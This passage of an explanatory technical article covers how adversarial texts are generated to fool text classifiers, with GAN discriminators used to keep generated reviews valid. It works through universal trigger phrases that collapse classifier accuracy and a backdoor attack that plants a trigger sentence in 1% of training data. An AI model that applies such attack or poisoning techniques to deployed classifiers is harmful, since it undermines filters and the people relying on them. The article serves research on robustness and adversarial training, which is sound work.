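# Why discriminators and min-max training make adversarial text more valid

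## What makes an adversarial text valid?

An adversarial text is one that a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, gets wrong but a human reader would get right. Researchers make such texts to find classifiers' weak points and to gather examples for repairing them. Most methods change a few words in an existing text. Others train a neural network to write misleading texts of its own. If training rewards this network only when the classifier labels a supposedly positive review as negative, the network learns to add words such as "bad", which make the review negative and the classifier's label correct. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin et al., 2020) proposes a remedy based on generative adversarial networks (GANs). The method trains additional networks to tell the generated texts from real ones, and the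 writing network has to fool these as well.

### Editing a text and writing one from scratch

A text classifier takes in a text and outputs one label from a fixed list, which for movie reviews is usually "positive" and "negative". One review from a standard research collection reads, "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." A working classifier labels it "positive". Classifiers also do more serious jobs. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) gives the example of a bank that might run each chatbot reply through a classifier before the customer sees it, to catch anything that could pass for financial advice. Some classifiers are small networks that learn from labelled examples. Others are general-purpose language models that receive only an instruction and the text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) sets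 out to attack this second kind. The classifier under attack is called the target classifier.

An editing attack starts from a review that the target classifier gets right and replaces words until the label changes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flips the classifier's label. The extra letter would not change any reader's opinion of the review. Edits are often about this small. According to *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), 66% of the adversarial movie reviews from CLARE, a well-known attack, differed from the original by a single word.

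The result was worse for the Jagger review, which Morris and colleagues ran through TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms. In the new version, the three "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counts as a success for the attack. But the new sentence hardly praises the film any more, so "negative" is a fair label.

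Editing methods also need a real text for every adversarial text they produce, so Ren and colleagues call them "pair-wise". Someone who wants many misleading positive reviews must first collect many positive reviews. Ren and colleagues' own system writes reviews from scratch. Its generator, the model that writes the adversarial texts, takes random numbers and an intended class, which is the class that human readers should assign to the result, and writes a new review. Once trained, it can produce an unlimited number of reviews.

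### The definition and its two extra demands

A definition that covers both methods comes from Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, who worked on images. It carries over to text without change. Let O be the set of legitimate inputs, o(x) the label that humans give to an input x, and f(x) the label that the classifier gives it. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of the set

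A = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

For an older, perturbation-based example x, a set of labelled test inputs must also contain an x′ that is within a small distance of x, that has the same human label as x, and that the classifier labels correctly. Unrestricted examples don't have to meet this condition, so every perturbation-based example is also an unrestricted one.

Besides the inequality, the definition requires two more things. One is that x belongs to O, which Song and colleagues took to be everything that looks realistic to humans. This matters because a classifier outputs a label for any string of words, including "motorbike the the riveting Apted". Humans have no label for that string, so the classifier's label can't be wrong.

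Someone must also know o(x). An edited text is given the original's label, on the assumption that a small change doesn't alter the class. A text generated from scratch has only an intended class y, which is what the operator asked for and may not be what the generator wrote. Suppose f(x) ≠ y, so the attack appears to have worked. If humans agree that the text is y, the classifier has made an error. If they do not, and there are only two classes, then o(x) = f(x) and the classifier is right.

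Determining o(x) therefore requires human judges. Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five crowd workers and took the majority vote, with an "N/A" button for images that were not legitimate or fitted no class. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter rule for a public contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. All the human judges had to agree on the label, and ambiguous pictures did not count. Ren and colleagues checked 100 generated reviews by hand for each setting of their system. People can do checks on this scale after training, but during training the generator produces thousands of texts that each need a verdict, so an automatic check has to replace the human reader.

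Attacks that edit an existing text can easily estimate validity by comparing each candidate with the original. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a recent attack of this type, scores each candidate partly on fluency and partly on similarity to the original. This similarity score can't be computed without a starting text.

### Attack success, validity and naturalness

Attack success, validity and naturalness are easy to confuse. An attack succeeds when the target classifier's label differs from the intended class, and a computer can count these successes. A text is valid when human readers assign it to its intended class, and natural when it reads like something a person wrote, whatever its class. The table shows that a text can have some of these properties without the others. It uses short variants of the Jagger review, with "positive" as the intended class throughout. The first and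 last rows are real, but the others are invented, and their classifier entries are assumed.

| "They deliver ..." | Fools the classifier | Valid | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride | no | yes | yes |
| a gripping and unexpectedly tender ride | yes | yes | yes |
| a riveting and startlingly amorous conveyance | yes | yes | no |
| a bad and surprisingly dull ride | yes | no | yes |
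| a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike | yes | no | no |

Only the second row shows what an attacker wants. The fourth needs particular attention because it passes as both a successful attack and ordinary English.

Papers define a valid adversarial text differently. Ren and colleagues describe it as one that humans put in the intended class and the target classifier does not, so their definition includes attack success. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) considers only the label that human readers give. The second definition is more useful because it separates validity from attack success, so a text can have either property without the other. The share of texts that have both can then be called the valid attack rate.

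Dyrmishi and colleagues also ran the largest test of whether edited texts still fit their original labels. They recruited 378 people to label more than 3,000 short reviews, some unaltered and some changed by one of nine attacks. Every altered review had already fooled its classifier. Readers gave the expected label to 72% of the altered reviews and 89% of the unaltered ones. The paper's headline figure is the remaining 28%, but readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of unaltered reviews, so the edits probably account for about 17 points. Results varied widely between attacks. Readers gave the expected label only 55% of the time for CLARE and another attack, BAE, which is little better than chance, but 86% of the time for TextFooler, which produced the motorbike example.

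That last figure can be right even though the judges whom Morris and colleagues recruited were on average unsure whether TextFooler's edits kept the meaning of a review. Validity depends only on the class, and a review can lose a good deal of its meaning and still come across as praise. An edit can also keep the meaning but change the class. Morris and colleagues point out that changing "why" to "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

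Naturalness doesn't guarantee validity either. In the same survey, readers suspected that a computer was involved in 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the untouched ones. They suspected this of 51% of BAE's reviews, a lower rate than for most attacks, yet BAE's reviews tied for the lowest validity. The rate was higher, at 64%, for reviews from an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, but readers still gave 87% of those reviews the expected label. A filter that rejected odd-sounding text would have kept many of the invalid reviews.

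How much naturalness matters depends on the use. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, note that a phishing email must look plausible to its victim, whereas an insult that gets past a content filter still works even if it is clumsy. They also treat suspicion as a matter of degree. A reader will dismiss "gaced" for "graced" as a typing error, but will be suspicious of a review that praises a film's "social textures and lifelike". Instead of asking readers, many researchers measure a text's perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts it. More fluent writing has lower perplexity. Perplexity alone does not measure whether a review belongs to the class it should.

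### Why an invalid text harms a defender

An attacker who produces an invalid text has mostly wasted effort. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that hate speech fails at its purpose if nobody perceives it as hateful. The consequences are worse for a defender, who generates adversarial texts, labels them, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier. This is called adversarial training. The label for a text generated from scratch is the intended class. If "a bad and surprisingly dull ride" goes into the training data as a positive review, it teaches the classifier that "bad" and "dull" are praise.

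*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues more generally that altering an input can change its meaning, so the usual practice of keeping the old label introduces errors into training. Morris and colleagues have some direct evidence for text. When they added 7,382 TextFooler reviews to a movie-review training set, accuracy on ordinary test reviews fell slightly. When they instead added 825 reviews from a stricter version of the attack, which accepted only very close synonyms, accuracy rose slightly. Both effects were small, and the first batch was nine times the size of the second, so the experiment cannot show whether bad labels or the number of added reviews caused the difference. Neither batch made the classifier noticeably harder to attack.

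Ren and colleagues got a more encouraging result. After adversarial training, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady, and its accuracy on new generated texts rose from zero to above 90%. But accuracy on the generated texts was measured against their intended class, so a classifier that had learned to label invalid texts "positive" would also score well.

### Generator, discriminator and min-max training

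The discriminator, an automatic stand-in for the human reader, comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). A GAN consists of two networks. The generator produces imitations of some kind of data, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an item is real. Training alternates between them. One step adjusts the discriminator to give real items higher probabilities and imitations lower ones. The next adjusts the generator so that the discriminator gives its imitations higher probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to police and counterfeiters, whose competition makes both improve. The process is called min-max training because the discriminator maximises the same score that the generator minimises.

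In Ren and colleagues' system, two kinds of network influence what the generator writes. The target classifier's weights stay fixed, and the generator is trained to make it output the wrong label. The discriminators, one for each class, keep learning throughout training. For example, the discriminator for positive reviews compares generated "positive" reviews with real positive ones.

### Three meanings of "trigger"

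Work on text classifiers uses the word "trigger" for three things. One is the universal trigger, a short run of words that changes a classifier's prediction when added to almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The Jagger review would look very strange with those words in front, but a reader would still take it as praise.

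In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a secret signal, called a trigger, in the training data. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, inserted an innocent sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", into some negative reviews and relabelled them as positive. A classifier trained on this data, only 1% of which was poisoned, labelled as positive about 95% of the negative reviews that contained the sentence. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes later versions that plant single words or a style, such as Biblical phrasing. Backdoor attacks require access to the classifier's training data, so they are a separate problem from the one that discriminators address.

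The remaining sense is the keyword flip, an inserted word that changes the class for humans as well as for the classifier. Ren and colleagues' "bad" is an example. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their search to avoid what they called "degenerate triggers", such as "amazing" in front of a negative review. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that the same kind of search, when allowed to use such words, returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. Typing "bad bad bad" cut it to 38%. They then added a penalty for high perplexity and a part-of-speech filter to make the triggers read more like English, and got "irredeemably disgusting garbage". This phrase is more fluent than "zoning tapping fiennes", but it is also a plain statement that the film is terrible.

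## Why does an attack loss alone produce obvious keywords?

The search worked correctly when it found "irredeemably disgusting garbage". It was looking for words that lower the attack loss, the training term that rewards a text when the target classifier misclassifies it, and an insult lowers that loss very effectively.

### What the loss measures

For a generated text x, Ren and colleagues use the attack loss

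L(x) = −log P(wrong class | x),

where P is the probability that the target classifier gives. Training averages this over the texts that the generator writes. Suppose the intended class is "positive", so the wrong class is "negative". If the classifier gives a review a 1% chance of being negative, the loss is 4.6. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 99% it is 0.01. It approaches zero as the probability of "negative" approaches one.

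The loss formula contains a text, a class and the classifier's fixed weights. An adversarial example must satisfy o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the human label and f(x) is the classifier's prediction, but the loss does not include o(x). It uses the intended class only to determine which class counts as wrong. "A bad and surprisingly dull ride" therefore gets a low loss, even though readers would agree with the classifier.

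With naive Bayes, a simple classifier that many spam filters have used, the texts with the lowest attack loss are those with the highest scores. As Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the classifier scores a text by adding the weights of its words to a constant for how common each class is. For movie reviews, a word's weight would be the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs in negative reviews than in positive ones, and the score s would be the log-odds that the review is negative. The attack loss is then log(1 + e^(−s)), which falls as s rises. A review with a 1% probability of being negative has a score of −4.6. Adding a word that is ten times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones raises the score by 2.3. Two such words bring the probability to 50%, and four bring it to 99%.

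The quickest way to lower the loss is to add the words with the largest weights, and in movie reviews many of those words condemn films. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly words are associated with each class in a standard collection of reviews. "Dull" and "worst" were both at the 99.99th percentile for the negative class.

Singla and colleagues found much the same thing in a trained neural sentiment classifier, which doesn't simply add up word weights. Their program starts from a row of repeated "the"s and keeps replacing words with whichever ones most raise the classifier's probability for a chosen class, which amounts to minimising the attack loss with no other term. For the negative class, one run produced a string that begins "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived ill-fitting aborted". A run for the positive class began "energizes energizes captivated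 energizes enthrall". The program had no reviews or list of sentiment words to draw on, so it recovered this vocabulary from the classifier alone.

Ren and colleagues' generator also has a training term that rewards it for reproducing real reviews word for word. They rejected the assumption that these near-copies would keep the class of the original review, because humans usually did not put the resulting texts in the intended class. The term measures how many words match, so a twelve-word review with one word changed still has eleven right. If the new word is "bad", the change worsens this term only slightly but greatly improves the attack loss. Ren and colleagues call using a few negative words the "easiest way" for the generator to reach its goal, and their experiment without discriminators supports this.

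A more accurate classifier probably makes the problem worse. The more closely its probabilities match human judgement, the more likely it is that a text it gives a 99% probability of being negative really is negative. The attacker needs a text that gets this score without being negative, but the attack loss is no lower for such a text than for one that really is negative.

### Why images and spam are more forgiving

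Many text attacks adapt methods first developed for images, where the missing human term does less damage. An attacker can very slightly shift each of the thousands of numbers that make up a digital image. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) notes that changes to an image can be virtually imperceptible, while replacing a single word can drastically alter what a sentence means. If an attacker caps the size of the change, a photograph of a bird still shows a bird however low the attack loss goes. No similar cap works for words, because there is no tiny step from "good" to a neighbouring word. Images lose this protection without the cap, so researchers who generated images from scratch still had to ask crowd workers what the images showed.

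Spam filtering is forgiving for another reason. In what Lowd and Meek call a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate email. They trained two kinds of filter on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Common English words helped, but a spammer generally needed around a thousand or more. Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better, and with the best lists 150 or fewer were enough. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30.

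These additions move the filter's score just as "bad" moves a sentiment classifier's, but the message is still spam because it still contains the advertisement. A review's class, by contrast, is the opinion it expresses, and the words with the largest weights express opinions, so adding them can change the review's true class.

### Searches with and without sentiment words

Wallace and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2019 and dealt with it by hand. Their search minimises the attack loss averaged over many reviews, each with the same trigger in front. It begins with "the the the" and a batch of positive reviews. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger word's vector, the list of numbers that stands for that word inside the classifier. If e is the vector of the current word and e′ that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

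(e′ − e) · ∇L.

This takes little enough compute to calculate for the entire vocabulary. The search tries the 20 most promising words, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, moves to the next position, and repeats until the trigger stops changing.

Nothing in this procedure favours odd words over insults, so Wallace and colleagues had to bar sentiment words, using a published list. The search then found "zoning tapping fiennes" for positive reviews and "comedy comedy blutarsky" for negative ones, where accuracy fell from 86.6% to 23.6%. They also attacked a classifier that reads words letter by letter. The four characters "u^{b", which no reader would take for an opinion about a film, cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. A search can therefore find real classifier errors once it can no longer rely on sentiment words.

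Arockiaraj and colleagues evidently left out the list when they built on this code in 2026, which is why their search produced "sucks lifeless lifeless". When they instead drew words at random and kept whichever gave the lowest loss, they got "pointless sooooo lifeless", which was nearly as effective, so the gradient was not responsible for the negative words. Searches for triggers that turn negative into positive also produced obvious sentiment words, such as "vividly thought-provoking captivating".

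The perplexity penalty and part-of-speech filter added later couldn't prevent obvious keywords, because both test whether a phrase resembles English, and a well-formed insult passes. They improved the grammar but didn't change the sentiment, and the resulting triggers lowered accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%.

How well a list of banned words works depends on which words it contains and how strictly it is enforced. Singla and colleagues report removing sentiment words with the same published list, but their triggers still include "useless endurance useless". Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) had more success in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. They also banned the listed words, to avoid "directly changing the instance's sentiment", and used a pretrained text generator to propose whole phrases. One of these, "the accident forced the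 empty windows shut down", is gloomy but doesn't judge a film.

| Words in front of positive reviews | Source | Sentiment words banned? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zoning tapping fiennes | Wallace and colleagues | yes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| the accident forced the empty windows shut down | Song, Yu and colleagues | yes | 89.0% | 27.0% |
| useless endurance useless | Singla and colleagues | reportedly | 93.6% | 9.6% |
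| bad bad bad (typed by hand) | Arockiaraj and colleagues | no | 91.0% | 37.8% |
| pointless sooooo lifeless | Arockiaraj and colleagues | no | 91.0% | 11.3% |
| sucks lifeless lifeless | Arockiaraj and colleagues | no | 91.0% | 8.6% |

The gap between 29% and 9% in the table may not be due only to sentiment words, because the two experiments differed in other ways. Arockiaraj and colleagues call their results "directly comparable" with those of 2019 because both used the same reviews, split the same way. But they measured accuracy on the development set, while Wallace and colleagues used the test set. Arockiaraj and colleagues' classifier also started from a higher accuracy, and they don't say what kind it was. Comparisons within the 2026 paper are safer, and there three words that anyone could have thought of cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half.

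### What human readers made of the results

None of these trigger papers reports asking people which class the altered reviews belonged to. Arockiaraj and colleagues used no human judges. Song, Yu and colleagues recruited crowd workers, who judged 44% of the reviews with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for triggers from the older search and 83% for untouched reviews. Those ratings don't measure whether the reviews still read as positive or negative.

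When a trigger is placed in front of a complete review, the correct label isn't obvious. One of the reviews in the 2026 paper starts "As surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph". With "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front, it contradicts itself. Some readers would call it negative, some would discount the first three words, and others might decline to label it. A generator that writes the whole review can reverse the sentiment more clearly, because it can write "bad" in place of the praise.

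Some human evidence comes from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025), which tests an editing attack on systems that detect misinformation. The attack finds the words that matter most to the classifier, uses a language model to generate replacements that fit the sentence, and keeps the versions that most reduce the probability of the original class. Among the versions that fool the classifier, it picks the one that an automatic measure rates closest in meaning to the original. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on several tasks.

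Human judges then rated a sample from the fact-checking task and found that 7% of the altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of the sample came from attacks on one classifier, and the average automatic similarity score for that classifier and task was 0.84 out of 1. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model supplied words that fitted grammatically but meant something else, including antonyms. Some of the 63% may still be valid, since a claim can change its meaning and keep its class. But the result shows how far a search can move from the original meaning when the classifier's output guides it and similarity is considered only at the end.

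### Is the classifier at fault after all?

Even "bad bad bad" arguably reveals a real weakness in the classifier. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single word should reveal the class in a language-understanding task. If there are two classes, each should have a probability of 50% given the presence of any one word. "Amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader takes the rest of the sentence into account. A classifier fails to do this if three words at the front outweigh twenty words of praise.

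Classifiers appear to rely on words that should hardly matter. One experiment gave classifiers single words with no other text and compared words strongly associated with a class in the training data with words that were not. The strongly associated words, which included "for" and "to", raised the probability of their class by 2 to 15 percentage points, depending on the class and the dataset.

Gardner and colleagues also concede that relying on "amazing" is useful when the only goal is to classify reviews accurately. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) takes a middle position, describing "amazing" as a genuine sign of positive sentiment that can still mislead a classifier in some contexts.

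*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes words that only correlate with a class from words that also help determine it. Suppose reviewers in some collection like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A classifier that relies on "pizza" will fail wherever people's tastes differ, while one that relies on "amazing" will fail only where the word is used in an unusual way.

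By this test, "fiennes" exposes a fault, since a surname doesn't make a review negative. Whether "bad" exposes one depends on the text. A classifier that predicts "negative" is wrong about "not bad at all" but right about "a bad and surprisingly dull ride". If it gives both texts the same probability of being negative, the attack loss is equally low for both. So even if Gardner and colleagues are right about the weakness, the loss can't direct a generator towards the texts that reveal it.

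The hardest case is the word "nobody", which comes from natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" in front of hypotheses that followed from their premises, and one classifier then labelled 99.43% of them as contradictions.

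They attribute this to bias in the training data. "Nobody" was the word in the hypotheses most strongly associated with contradiction. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found that 96% of its uses in that dataset occur in contradictions. A classifier could learn to predict "contradiction" whenever the word appears, without using the premise.

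Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, interpret the same result differently, arguing that such triggers change the meaning of the text, so the classifier's new answer is correct. They later ran into the same problem with negations in fact checking. Eisenstein's test gives their argument some support, because adding a negation to a sentence generally changes what follows from it.

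Each explanation fits part of the evidence. "Nobody" negates, but Wallace and colleagues found that "tv" lowered accuracy almost as much, cutting one classifier's accuracy on entailments from about 89% to 1.45%. "Tv" can't turn a true statement into a false one, so bias in the data explains its effect better. With "nobody", the correct label depends on how a reader interprets the result. In one of Verma and Agarwal's examples, the premise is "A woman in a purple shirt buying food from a street vendor", and the hypothesis with the trigger added is "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". A reader who mentally repairs this to "nobody makes a purchase" will call it a contradiction, while one who skips the stray word will say that it follows from the premise. A reader who finds it meaningless will give no label, in which case it isn't an adversarial example.

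The choice matters in practice to anyone who trains on such texts. Verma and Agarwal added triggers to 3,000 training examples, kept the original labels and retrained their classifier. Its accuracy on entailments with triggers in front rose from 26% to 90%. The accuracy would have risen whether or not the triggers changed the meaning. If they didn't, the classifier had learned to disregard irrelevant words, but if "nobody" made those hypotheses false, it had learned to ignore a negation.

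## How does a discriminator pull generated text toward real text?

Neither the attack loss nor the discriminator has a term for the human label, but the discriminator compares generated texts with real texts that people have already labelled. People who praise a film rarely call it "bad" or "dull", so the discriminator can easily detect generated "positive" reviews full of those words. The mathematics of GANs shows how strongly this comparison pulls generated text toward real text and when an attack loss overcomes that pull.

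### The best possible discriminator

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x among real texts of the intended class, q(x) the probability that the generator writes it, and D(x) the discriminator's output for it. Goodfellow and colleagues train both networks on a single quantity:

V = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))].

E_p is the average over real texts, E_q is the average over generated texts, and the logarithms are natural. The discriminator is trained to raise V and the generator to lower it. A discriminator that assigns every real text a 99% probability of being real, and every generated text 1%, scores −0.02. One that can't distinguish them and assigns 50% to every text scores −1.39.

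If the generator stays fixed, simple calculus gives the best discriminator, one text at a time. A text x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. This is highest where p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), so

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

If a pile of texts is half real and half generated, the best discriminator's output for a text x, written D*(x), is the share of the copies of x that are real. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this discriminator as a local density ratio, because its output for x depends only on how common x is in each half. Grammar, meaning and sentiment affect the output only through those two frequencies.

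Putting D* back into V shows what the generator minimises when it faces the best discriminator:

V = 2·JSD(p, q) − log 4.

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(x) log(a(x)/b(x)),

which is zero when a and b are identical and becomes large when a often produces texts that are rare under b. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares p and q with their even mixture, m = (p + q)/2:

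JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

*The relativistic discriminator* (2018) notes that JSD has a minimum of zero, when the discriminator can do no better than 50% on any text, and a maximum of log 2 (about 0.69), when it can separate real from generated texts perfectly. V therefore ranges from −1.39 to 0, and Goodfellow and colleagues prove that it reaches its minimum only when q = p. With no other training term, an ideal generator would write real positive reviews at their real frequencies, so its output would be exactly as valid as the real reviews.

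### How an overused word becomes costly

Suppose that "bad" appears in 1% of real positive reviews but in 50% of the generated ones, and that the discriminator checks only for this word. Its optimal score for a review that contains "bad" is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.50), or 2%. For a review without the word, it is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.50), or 66%. The generator can therefore raise a review's score by leaving the word out.

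The pressure eases as the generator improves. Once "bad" appears in only 5% of generated reviews, a review that contains it scores 17%. At 1%, it scores 50%, the same as a review without the word, and the pressure is gone. A list of banned words would also rule out "not bad at all". A discriminator penalizes "bad" only when generated reviews use it more often than people who liked a film do, and one that processes whole phrases can learn which uses are normal.

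Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, describe the same process for a simple text generator that picks each word independently. A discriminator finds a word that is much more common in real text than in generated text, or the reverse. The generator adjusts that word's probability, and the cycle repeats. If the process converges, the generator's word frequencies match those of real text.

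The generator's loss affects how strongly it responds to the discriminator. In the original game it minimises log(1 − D(x)). Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this works poorly early in training, when the discriminator rejects almost everything, and suggest minimising −log D(x) instead. A discriminator typically computes the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), before converting them to a probability. As the log-odds rise, the original loss falls at a rate of D and the alternative at a rate of 1 − D. If the discriminator gives "a bad, bad film" a 0.1% probability of being real, those rates are 0.001 and 0.999, so the original loss provides very little gradient for correcting the texts that most need it.

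### How gradients pass through words

All of this requires a way to calculate which changes would raise the generator's score. This is possible for an image generator because a tiny change in a pixel produces a tiny change in the discriminator's output. A text generator, however, computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picks one word. If the probability of "bad" falls from 50% to 49%, the chosen word usually stays the same, and so does the score. The gradient through the choice is therefore zero.

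Ren and colleagues' system gets round this with the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced as a smooth imitation of a random choice. It starts from an exact method of sampling. If word i has probability π_i, draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1, compute the noise g_i = −log(−log u_i), and choose the word with the highest log π_i + g_i. This picks each word with exactly the right probability. The Gumbel-softmax then replaces "choose the highest" with a set of weights:

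y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ).

The weights add up to one, and the temperature τ controls how evenly they are spread. If "riveting" has a probability of 70%, "bad" 20% and "dull" 10%, and the noise is equal for all three, then the weights at a temperature of 5 are 41%, 32% and 28%. At 0.5 they are 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 0.1 "riveting" has nearly all the weight. The discriminator receives the weighted average of the three word vectors instead of the vector for a single word. A small change in the probability of "bad" now slightly changes the average, so the gradient can pass back to the generator. The gradient of the attack loss passes back through the target classifier in the same way, which is why this kind of attack needs access to the classifier's weights.

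Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the temperature. At low temperatures, the weights come close to selecting a single word, but the gradients vary greatly between samples. At high temperatures, the gradients are steadier, but the input is a mix of several words. They usually start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. They also describe a "straight-through" version that passes a single word forward and uses the smooth weights only to compute the gradient.

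Because real text has exactly one word in each position, a discriminator could learn to reject anything blurred without learning anything about the choice of words. In *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016) dealt with this by blurring the real data too. They gave each correct character a probability of about 90%, spread the rest over the other characters and applied the same noise. Their test used only 5,000 arithmetic strings of at most 12 characters, such as "x + x − x/x". Some generated strings were very close to the training data, while others broke the rules of arithmetic notation. The experiment showed that gradients could reach the generator, but not that the method could produce good prose.

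An older alternative avoids the blur. The generator samples real words, gets a score for the whole text, and makes the choices behind high-scoring texts more likely. The resulting gradient estimate is right on average but very noisy. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, which generated images of handwritten digits from choices among ten options, this method reached a loss of 110.6, compared with 101.5 for the Gumbel-softmax (lower is better).

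### Adding the attack loss

The generator now minimises both the discriminator's term and the attack loss multiplied by the attack weight φ. The attack loss is −log f(wrong | x), where f(wrong | x) is the target classifier's probability of the wrong class.

The best compromise has a simple formula if the discriminator's term is the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*, Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016) trained a network that sharpens images, using the negative of the discriminator's log-odds as its loss. For the best discriminator, D*/(1 − D*) equals p/q, so the average loss over generated items is the average of log(q/p), which is KL(q‖p). Kusner and Hernández-Lobato used the same loss for their strings.

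With this choice, the generator minimises

E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] − φ·E_q[log f(wrong | x)].

The two averages combine into one:

E_q[log(q(x) / (p(x)·f(wrong | x)^φ))].

This is the KL divergence between q and a new distribution, apart from a constant that the generator can't influence. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the ideal generator is

q*(x) ∝ p(x) · f(wrong | x)^φ.

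The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula describes real text reweighted toward the classifier's mistakes. Someone with an endless supply of real positive reviews could get the same result without a generator by keeping each review with probability f(wrong | x)^φ. A text that never occurs among real positive reviews has p(x) = 0, so it would never appear, even if it fooled the classifier completely.

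The same formula describes a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to write texts that earn a high reward, and a penalty based on the KL divergence keeps it close to the model it started from. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best model under this arrangement is

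π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. If the reward is log f(wrong | x) and β is 1/φ, the second factor becomes f(wrong | x)^φ. The difference is in the first factor, which is a language model in one case and the real texts of one class in the other.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The starting model is the prior, a set of beliefs about which texts are likely, and the reward is evidence that shifts them. They also show that without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the text or texts with the highest reward. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nothing in the objective favours variety. A more accurate attack loss would therefore still need a second term to keep the generator from repeating the same review.

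### Four texts and five attack weights

A made-up example shows how the two factors trade off. Suppose there are only four distinct positive reviews, with the frequencies and classifier outputs in this table. One in a thousand positive reviews is "A bad, bad film", perhaps because someone mislabelled it.

| Text | Share of real positive reviews | Classifier's probability of "negative" | Human reading |
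|---|---|---|---|
| a warm, funny film | 60% | 2% | positive |
| a quietly devastating film | 30% | 40% | positive |
| not a dull minute in it | 9.9% | 70% | positive |
| a bad, bad film | 0.1% | 99% | negative |

Only "not a dull minute in it" is a valid attack, since the classifier labels it negative and people read it as praise. The classifier still labels "a quietly devastating film" as positive, because it gives "negative" a probability of 40%, which is below half. The attack loss alone would make the generator write "a bad, bad film" every time, because that phrase has the highest probability of "negative".

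The next table gives each text's share of the ideal generator's output, according to the reweighting formula. The attack success rate is the combined share of the two texts that the classifier labels negative.

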